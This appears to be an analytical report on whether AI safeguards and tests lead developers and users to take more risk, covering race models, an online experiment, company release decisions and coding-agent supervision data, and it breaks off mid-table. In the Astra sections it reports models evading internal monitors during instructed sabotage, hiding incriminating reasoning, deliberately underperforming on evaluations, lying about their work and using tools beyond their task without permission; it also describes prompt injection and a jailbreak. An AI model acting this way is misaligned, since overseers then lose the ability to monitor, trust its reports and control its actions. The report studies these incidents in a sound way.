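A net increase in risk is possible in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular formula for how performance determines the winner. The single-developer calculation assumes something close to the first requirement, which is why backfiring looks so common there. Backfiring therefore depends largely on whether a technique that makes one generation of models safer works equally well on much stronger ones, which would make those models more attractive to release. The case for backfiring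 is weaker if the benefit fades as models improve.

Competition makes companies accept more risk, but this also leaves them with less caution to give up when the technology becomes safer. A fierce race could therefore have a high level of risk and very little risk compensation.

### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on military competition, gives the clearest example of a safety improvement backfiring between rivals. It models two states that each want to be first to use a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and some chance each period of moving up a level. It can wait, or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The strongest version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. At the third level, the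 technology is perfectly safe, so a state can benefit from waiting.

Each state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is enmity, or how bad it is to see the other side win. In one example, enmity is low (0.3), one state starts a level ahead, and each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more. A state that holds back by one level runs a 5% risk of disaster each time it deploys. The table shows what happens as the strongest version gets safer. Stafford and colleagues give the patterns of behaviour, and the total risks follow from their rules and parameter values.

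| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the second catches up, both deploy a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits; if it catches up, both deploy their strongest | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 17% |
| 5% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 5% |

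Cutting the strongest version's risk by about a quarter, from 22% to 16%, more than quadruples the total risk. Once both states have abandoned caution, each further safety improvement lowers the total risk. But even at 5%, the lowest value the example allows, disaster is slightly more likely than it was when both states waited for fear of the strongest version.

Higher enmity makes matters worse overall but reduces this problem. A state that dreads losing will deploy its strongest version even when the risk is high, so safety improvements reduce its caution less and are more likely to lower total risk. In the examples, reducing enmity never increases total risk, but later safety improvements then have to be larger to lower it.

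Risk-taking also depends on the size of the gap between the two sides. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning with a weaker version of the technology may gamble, then become more careful if it catches up. A state with almost no chance of winning gives up and waits, which is safer still. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people also took more risks when they fell behind.

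The jumps in the table are sudden partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. With more versions, they would probably adjust more gradually. The figures also assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. States that failed to coordinate on caution would be less cautious to begin with, so their caution could fall by less. However, Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can backfire when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, when there are more than two states, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

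### Helping the more careful developer

If safer technology can backfire, one alternative is to strengthen the developer that worries most about safety. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect this to work: when further progress brings diminishing benefits, a developer that is doing well can give up more progress for safety. But the developer's rivals will also respond.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this by letting developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster rise with its spending on safety, and may fall as its performance improves:

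odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ performance^θ

performance = B × (performance computing)^β

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, α and β measure how well each scales, and θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. So cheaper computing for everyone makes identical developers safer only if safety improves enough to offset the added difficulty of making stronger systems safe.

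Now suppose that only one developer gets the subsidy. If that developer believes safety is expensive and its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising the rival. If the subsidised developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy can often *reduce* safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful developer can't offset this. The rival has no reason to feel safer and takes more risk because it has fallen behind, so this isn't strictly risk compensation.

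The result also depends on what "careful" means. If a developer is careful because it thinks a disaster would be especially bad, it is often better to subsidise its less worried competitor. The subsidy takes some pressure off the competitor, and the worried developer won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

A very large subsidy works in all these cases, because no rival can compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that valued more performance for its own sake might keep spending the subsidy on performance even without a rival. The advantage of backing the much more careful developer further assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it no longer holds when every competitor can cause one.

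Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepted a claim when it held in all of them. Their claims therefore describe regularities in the cases tested and have not been proved. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three researchers, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

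### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models allow developers to react to each other over time, but the models differ in whether fear of a catastrophe restrains developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop, at speeds from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits.

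The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety. In the simplest version, the rate of disasters is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate a with its own capability and shrink at a rate b with its rival's. For firms that start level with each other and with safety:

- only racing is an equilibrium if λ is below (1 − g)(a − b);
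- only pacing is an equilibrium if λ is above (1 − g)a;
- both are equilibria in between.

With a = 2 and b = 1, this gives two very different answers about safer technology:

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Danger of being ahead of safety (λ) | Racing only if λ is below | Pacing only if λ is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
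| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

Between the first row and the second, it becomes less dangerous for capability to get ahead of safety, perhaps because accidents can be contained better. The firms respond by racing, and go from no risk to a lasting risk. Between the second row and the third, safety research speeds up and the firms stop racing. Keeping capability level with safety now means giving up much less growth, so going faster is no longer worth the risk of a disaster.

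The firms in the third row convert every advance in safety into capability, developing at a speed of 0.8 compared with 0.5 in the first row. The risk stays at zero because they wait for each safety advance before adding capability. Secrecy can undermine this pacing when λ lies between the two thresholds, because a firm that develops in secret for long enough can build a lead before its rival responds. Above the upper threshold, as in the third row, pacing remains an equilibrium no matter how long a firm can hide its progress.

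Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a winner-takes-all race, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth 10 and the expected loss from a catastrophe is 50 for everyone, whoever deploys first. Deploying first is then worth −40, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −50. If safety work cuts the expected loss to 5, the values become 5 and −5, so deploying first is still better by 10.

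Making a catastrophe less harmful would therefore not speed up such a race or cause risk compensation, because fear wasn't restraining anyone. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can sometimes count on its rival to slow down too, so caution improves safety. So whether safety work changes developers' behaviour may depend on whether they think their own restraint affects anyone else's.

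Competition doesn't always lead to less safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers companies that pay for access to a language model, build products on it and invest to reduce accidents. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. These companies compete in a product market with no single prize for arriving first, so the result is weak evidence about a race to build the most powerful system.

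Gan calculates the risk in a race that does have such a prize. When three companies each devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If a rule made each of them use 25% for safety, the chance would fall to 53.6%. Devoting more computing power to safety thus lowers risk among companies that are already racing, as we would expect from the earlier models. A common rule on the speed of research, chosen to suit the companies' joint interests, would lower the chance of a catastrophe to 4.1%.

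The 75% is an input from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model is therefore not evidence of how fast real companies are racing, or of how dangerous that racing is.

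## Do AI developers take more risk once safeguards and tests are in place?

The closest thing to a controlled test of this question is an online game played by members of the public. The rest of the evidence comes from cases where companies released a system, delayed a release or changed their rules shortly after adding a safeguard or getting a test result.

### A race with three levels of risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival chose. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20%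 chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this depended on how often they had played Unsafe:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main regressions cover 338 people and leave out the first round.

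| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Chance of a setback for a winner who played Unsafe that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

People did not play Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would. People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task did not play Unsafe more often either.

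The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. People in this group played Unsafe somewhat more often. The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but that comparison treats paired players as independent when each was reacting to the other. The difference is not significant in the main regressions, which account for this and adjust for nationality. The nationality adjustment matters because 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

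Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the change in risk. If behaviour had stayed the same, cutting the maximum from 60% to 10% would have lowered the chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6%. With the extra Unsafe play, the chance was 6.4%, so about 3% of the expected reduction was lost.

The rules help to explain why a high maximum risk deterred so few people. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, a player who always plays Safe against a rival who does the same will tie and earn 59 units. Playing Unsafe in just one round is enough to win outright, and it earns about 99 units on average, because the chance of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%.

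The rival's last move predicted Unsafe play better than the level of risk did. In the main regressions, players who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. In the model the researchers had planned in advance, the ratio was about 1.3, which was just short of statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. The effect is significant in only one of the main models, and there it applies to rounds after both players chose Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, that model's estimates are reversed, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all of these race effects after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so the effects are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

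The game offers weak evidence that lowering a risk does little to encourage people to take it when they are mainly reacting to a rival. This agrees with the theory that people compensate little for a safeguard when fear wasn't holding them back. But no player received a safeguard during play, and each faced the same maximum risk throughout, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a risk falls. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, unlike most harm from AI.

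### Altman's reason for relaxing ChatGPT

Companies rarely name one safeguard as their reason for loosening another, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and built new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, Altman also promised that users would soon have more control over the chatbot's personality and that verified adults would get erotica around December.

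Altman said OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues only about a month after he launched a 120-day plan for new protections, Keegan points out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*. OpenAI named the eight members of its expert council on well-being the same day.

About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for conversations about mental health. If harm per conversation had fallen by that much, there would have had to be roughly three to five times as many risky conversations to cancel the benefit. But OpenAI both set the standards and ran the tests, and a bad response is only a rough measure of harm. Relaxing the restrictions could also increase both the number of risky conversations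 and the risk in each one.

In February 2026, four months after Altman's post, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. So the company was still improving how it detected the problem after announcing that it had dealt with it.

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a warmer default tone and a choice of personalities. But the company twice delayed allowing erotica in ChatGPT, then shelved the plan in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before launching it. In September 2026 the feature still had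 no launch date, and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

For 13- to 17-year-olds, however, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT in August 2026 with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026).

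Whether the loosening for adults was risk compensation depends on the baseline, as it did in the PrEP studies. Compared with the restrictive months before October 2025, OpenAI was taking more risk and gave a safeguard as its reason. But Altman wanted ChatGPT to behave more like GPT-4o, an older model that users had liked. Compared with the GPT-4o period, the change in personality was largely a return to earlier behavior with better protection. Allowing erotica would have gone further than before, so it is the clearer example of compensation, but OpenAI held it back.

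OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive to relax the restrictions. Altman acknowledged that they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people, and Axios noted that relaxing them could help sell subscriptions. With weaker safeguards, OpenAI might still have loosened the restrictions, or done so later, or not at all. Altman's statement is good evidence that the company believed in its protections, but it may also have been a justification for something the company already wanted to do.

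### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. As a safeguard, these companies can remove dangerous material from the training data. Suppose a company's previous model scored 40% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 80%, but would have scored 90% without this safeguard. The company then publishes the new model's weights.

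The removal reverses a fifth of the increase in the score. The published model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. If a higher score means more danger, the company has accepted more risk than it did before.

Publishing the weights after the removal would be compensation if the company had planned to keep the model private at a score of 90% and decided to publish because the score fell to 80%. If the company always publishes its weights, it would probably have published these without the removal too, so the removal makes the release slightly safer and no change in behaviour offsets the benefit.

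A company that publishes its model's weights also has less reason to feel reassured by such a safeguard than one that keeps its model on its own servers. An attacker with the weights can train the model on the missing material, and the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How company frameworks tie release to safeguards

Several AI companies have written policies that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they must do if a model has them. These policies began as voluntary commitments, though some disclosure laws now require them. Usually, the company tests a model, compares the result with a threshold and, if the model has crossed it, applies specified safeguards before going further.

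OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of senior staff reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then OpenAI's leadership decides how to proceed.

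Such a policy makes release depend on safeguards. If a company would have kept a model private without them, the public is exposed to the model's risks only because the safeguards allowed its release. People who work on these policies would call this success, because the aim is to give the public the benefits of a powerful model once the risk is low enough. It becomes a problem if the safeguards are weaker than the company thinks, or if the company gradually accepts more risk as "low enough".

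The framework's wording allows such drift. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the current framework better than the old one but objects that it generally does not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Two people could therefore apply "sufficiently minimized" to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps, whereas its earlier policy had ruled out anything above "medium risk". Part of the difference is a change of labels, so this is not a plain case of safeguards leading to more permissive rules. Under the earlier policy, OpenAI rated a model *after* its safeguards were in place, so a dangerous model with strong safeguards could already count as medium. Under the new one, it rates the model's abilities first and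 then assesses the safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once tied release to safeguards more strictly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version defined levels of capability, set the protections required at each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them.

Anthropic applied the policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes security measures to make the model's weights harder to steal and a narrow set of safeguards to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer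 rule out that need, as it had done for earlier models.

If those protections had not been ready, Anthropic's policy at the time would have required it to wait or to run more tests in the hope of ruling out the danger. Anthropic could therefore probably release Opus 4 sooner because of the protections. But it could also have changed the policy, as it did nine months later.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version (Anthropic, 2026). According to Firstpost, the company would no longer commit to pausing or delaying a model whose abilities had outpaced its safety measures, and it attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, provides for regular risk reports with outside review and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

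This was a move towards accepting more risk, but it was not risk compensation. Anthropic gave pressure from rivals as the reason, and did not claim that a new protection had made a pause unnecessary. The change may even leave less room for compensation. Before it, finishing a missing safeguard could allow a release that would otherwise have been blocked. Now that a missing safeguard no longer has to block a release, finishing it has less effect on the timing.

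### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the release rule to a more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two events together led OpenAI to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from graded attempts) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold, stopped other work with Astra until that work met new security rules, and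 monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. The monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored systems.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company extended the same kind of monitoring to customers who use the model with tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model's fuller cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through a programme for defenders.

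Under OpenAI's own rules, the safeguards permitted the release, because a model at this level could not be released without them. This is more believable because the company stopped training in August, when continuing would have saved computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the rules as binding inside the company and reports that staff paused work that did not comply.

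However, commercial pressure might have led OpenAI to make a September release even with weaker safeguards. The company was bringing out models quickly, and Astra was its strongest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the rules were not a fixed barrier. The safeguards most plausibly affected both the date and the form of the release, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

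The effect on total harm is just as hard to judge. Some of OpenAI's measurements suggest that the risk per use has fallen a lot. One concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. In an automated test, 0.21% of attempts succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% for earlier models, so people could use the model about eighteen times as much before the number of successful attacks returned to its old level.

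In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. But expected harm also depends on how much damage each incident does. If a more capable model did three times as much damage per incident, expected harm would be 50% higher even with half as many incidents.

Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control over the written reasoning that monitors read and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. So a safeguard that helped justify the release had weakened in one respect by the time Astra was released. OpenAI disclosed this and said most of the failures came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

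### The cases against the five checks

The checks that separated good PrEP studies from bad ones show how little these cases can establish.

| Case | Known and believed in? | Measurement unchanged? | Riskier behaviour began only afterwards? | Comparison group? | Harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI race game | Yes, players knew their risk | Yes | Not tested | Yes, but recruited at different times | Yes, by formula |
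| ChatGPT restrictions | Yes, by Altman's account | No, new tests and tools | Partly | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | No, more monitoring | Unclear | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No, more monitoring | Unclear | No | No |

Both companies knew about their safeguards and appear to have believed in them. The main problem is that we can't compare their decisions with what they would have done without those safeguards. A rival company is a poor substitute because it has different models, customers and rules. An earlier release by the same company is also a poor substitute because it involved a weaker model in a different market.

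Internal launch plans would be better evidence. Suppose a company planned to release a model in March, then moved the release to January because a new filter performed well. The original schedule would show roughly when the company would have released the model without the filter. Companies seldom publish such plans, so this kind of risk compensation could be common without the public knowing.

Counts of incidents would not answer the question, because OpenAI began monitoring all customers' use of Astra with tools only when it released the model. The lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health cannot answer it either. The February update reports that lawyers planned to file new cases, but the filing dates would not show whether the conversations took place before or after OpenAI changed the restrictions.

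### Can a good test result give false assurance?

A model can do well on a safety evaluation for reasons that have little to do with safety. One argument is that such results give developers false assurance, so they believe a model with a better score is safer and give it more freedom than it should have.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in widely used benchmarks. They combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general ability, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked how closely safety scores correlated with that measure.

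Scores on two benchmarks that researchers use for alignment (how well a model does what people want) correlated strongly with general ability. The correlations were 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two answers. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore improve its alignment scores simply by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

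One reply is that a score can be accurate even if it correlates with ability. A more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents at random. But they object that such a score does not show whether safety has improved *more* than the power to do harm, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know about both.

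A second reply is that release thresholds depend heavily on tests of dangerous abilities, such as OpenAI's tests of whether a model can break into well-protected systems. A high score on these tests indicates greater danger. More capable models cross more thresholds, and each threshold brings new safeguards or restrictions. A link between scores and general ability therefore leads to more caution, whereas on alignment benchmarks it makes more capable models look safer. The models in *Safetywashing* are also several generations old, and its figures describe particular benchmarks rather than the tests that companies now use to approve a release.

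The second reply works only if the model performs as well as it can when tested. In an OpenAI test, Astra was able to deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A model that did this unprompted could look less dangerous than it was and avoid the safeguards its real abilities called for. Alignment tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

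The standard a developer chooses also affects how safe a model appears. In OpenAI's tests for users under 18, Astra did better than the previous model in all six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. A month after the release, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These findings are compatible because OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor on deliberately difficult cases, while Common Sense Media judged the product against what it thinks teenagers need. A developer that only compares each model with the last will nearly always find some reassuring results.

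### When tests delay or narrow a release

Test results have also stopped releases from which companies had much to gain. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. In internal tests, however, the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and services beyond what its task called for, without asking permission.

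OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, partly because of better alignment results.

This case comes close to providing the missing comparison, because OpenAI had already planned an October launch when bad test results led it to cancel. The case also passes the check on timing. The results may not have been the only cause, since the Hugging Face incident had made the company more cautious, but OpenAI's head of safety systems named them as the reason. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling but objects that a private company should not make that decision.

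Test results can also narrow access after a release. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5, the full version of the same system, for trusted partners because of its hacking abilities. Sherwood News reported that the US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Officials had evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's restrictions, and Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed some of those restrictions. Anthropic played down the finding but switched off both models for everyone.

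The Fable 5 case is useful because confidence in a safeguard fell while the model stayed the same. Public access depended on restrictions that kept people away from the most dangerous abilities, and it ended within days of evidence that those restrictions might fail. Wider use had therefore depended on confidence in the safeguard. But the government forced the decision, so the case shows that safeguards affect how much exposure regulators will tolerate and reveals less about what Anthropic would have chosen. The case also has no comparison group, and the report mentions no harm from the jailbreak.

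Counting these cases can't show whether tests restrain developers more often than they reassure them. A cancelled launch makes news, and a company may want credit for its caution, but outsiders can't tell when a good test result has brought a launch forward by a month.

OpenAI's restraint is also evidence that good test results reassure it. If bad alignment results can stop GPT-6.1 Astra, good ones must have helped GPT-6 Astra go ahead, unless OpenAI ignores favourable results. Whether the tests make the public safer overall depends mainly on how often they are wrong, especially how often a model passes when it should have failed.

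## Do users supervise AI agents less when a safeguard is added?

Companies rarely publish the plans that would show whether a safeguard changed their decisions, but software can log how closely people supervise an AI agent. The best records come from coding agents. Besides writing code, these agents run commands, edit files and connect to other services, and many ask the user for permission before doing so.

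The logs show that many people were supervising agents loosely long before an automated check became standard. They therefore had less supervision to give up, and it is hard to prove that the check changed their behaviour.

### Approval prompts and auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Some users turned off the prompts with a bypass mode, which lets the agent act without any check.

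Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead, and so do edits within the project, which the user can review later. A separate model checks most other actions before they run and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

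Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts. The company calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. Auto mode began as an option. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

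Risk compensation after switching to auto mode would have to be a choice users make, such as assigning riskier tasks or reading less of the finished code. A fall in approvals would not count, because auto mode removes the approval prompts whether or not the user feels safer.

### Supervision before the new default

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual actions. That difference is stronger evidence of carelessness, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

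Users' settings are clearer evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

Auto mode was already available as an option by then. For the months before it existed, the best source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and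 stepping in when something goes wrong.

More interruptions per turn may not mean closer supervision, though, because each turn may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each message set off about five actions for novices and twelve for experts. If new users resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, interruptions fell with experience from 1 per 100 actions (5% of turns ÷ 5 actions per turn) to 0.75 per 100 (9% ÷ 12). This estimate is rough because expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code.

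Selection probably also explains some of the rise in automatic approval. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent this heavily may have been more willing than other new users to approve its actions automatically from the start.

Only a small minority of turns became much longer. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

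### What people catch, and what the check catches

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring, and approving the prompt did no damage. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

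The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. From these counts we can work out how much protection would disappear if people stopped reviewing commands entirely:

| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands that get through, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| People only | 910 |
| The check and people, who review as before | 110 |
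| The check only | 116 |

Adding the check would stop 800 more commands if people kept reviewing as before, and 794 more if they stopped reviewing. Ending review would therefore offset less than 1% of the check's benefit (6 ÷ 800). The testers had little caution to give up, like developers who already release all they can.

This result covers only dangerous commands, and people supervise agents for other reasons too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason they gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and 51% stepped in because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. If auto mode leads people to watch less, they may miss code that does the wrong thing, which a test of dangerous commands doesn't measure. The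 testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at stake might read more carefully.

Fewer prompts could improve supervision. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on how often agents should consult people, argues that routine requests use up the attention people need for dangerous ones, so a system that asks more often can be less safe. If auto mode leaves people more attentive to the few requests that remain, the offset on those requests would be negative.

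### How much more use would cancel the gain?

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

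Suppose these rates held for all sessions. Auto mode would then cut the risk per session by 62%, and use would have to grow to about 2.6 times its old level (6.3 ÷ 2.4) to cancel the gain:

| Sessions for every 100 before | Sessions with serious unintended harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0% |
| 125 | 3.0 | 15% |
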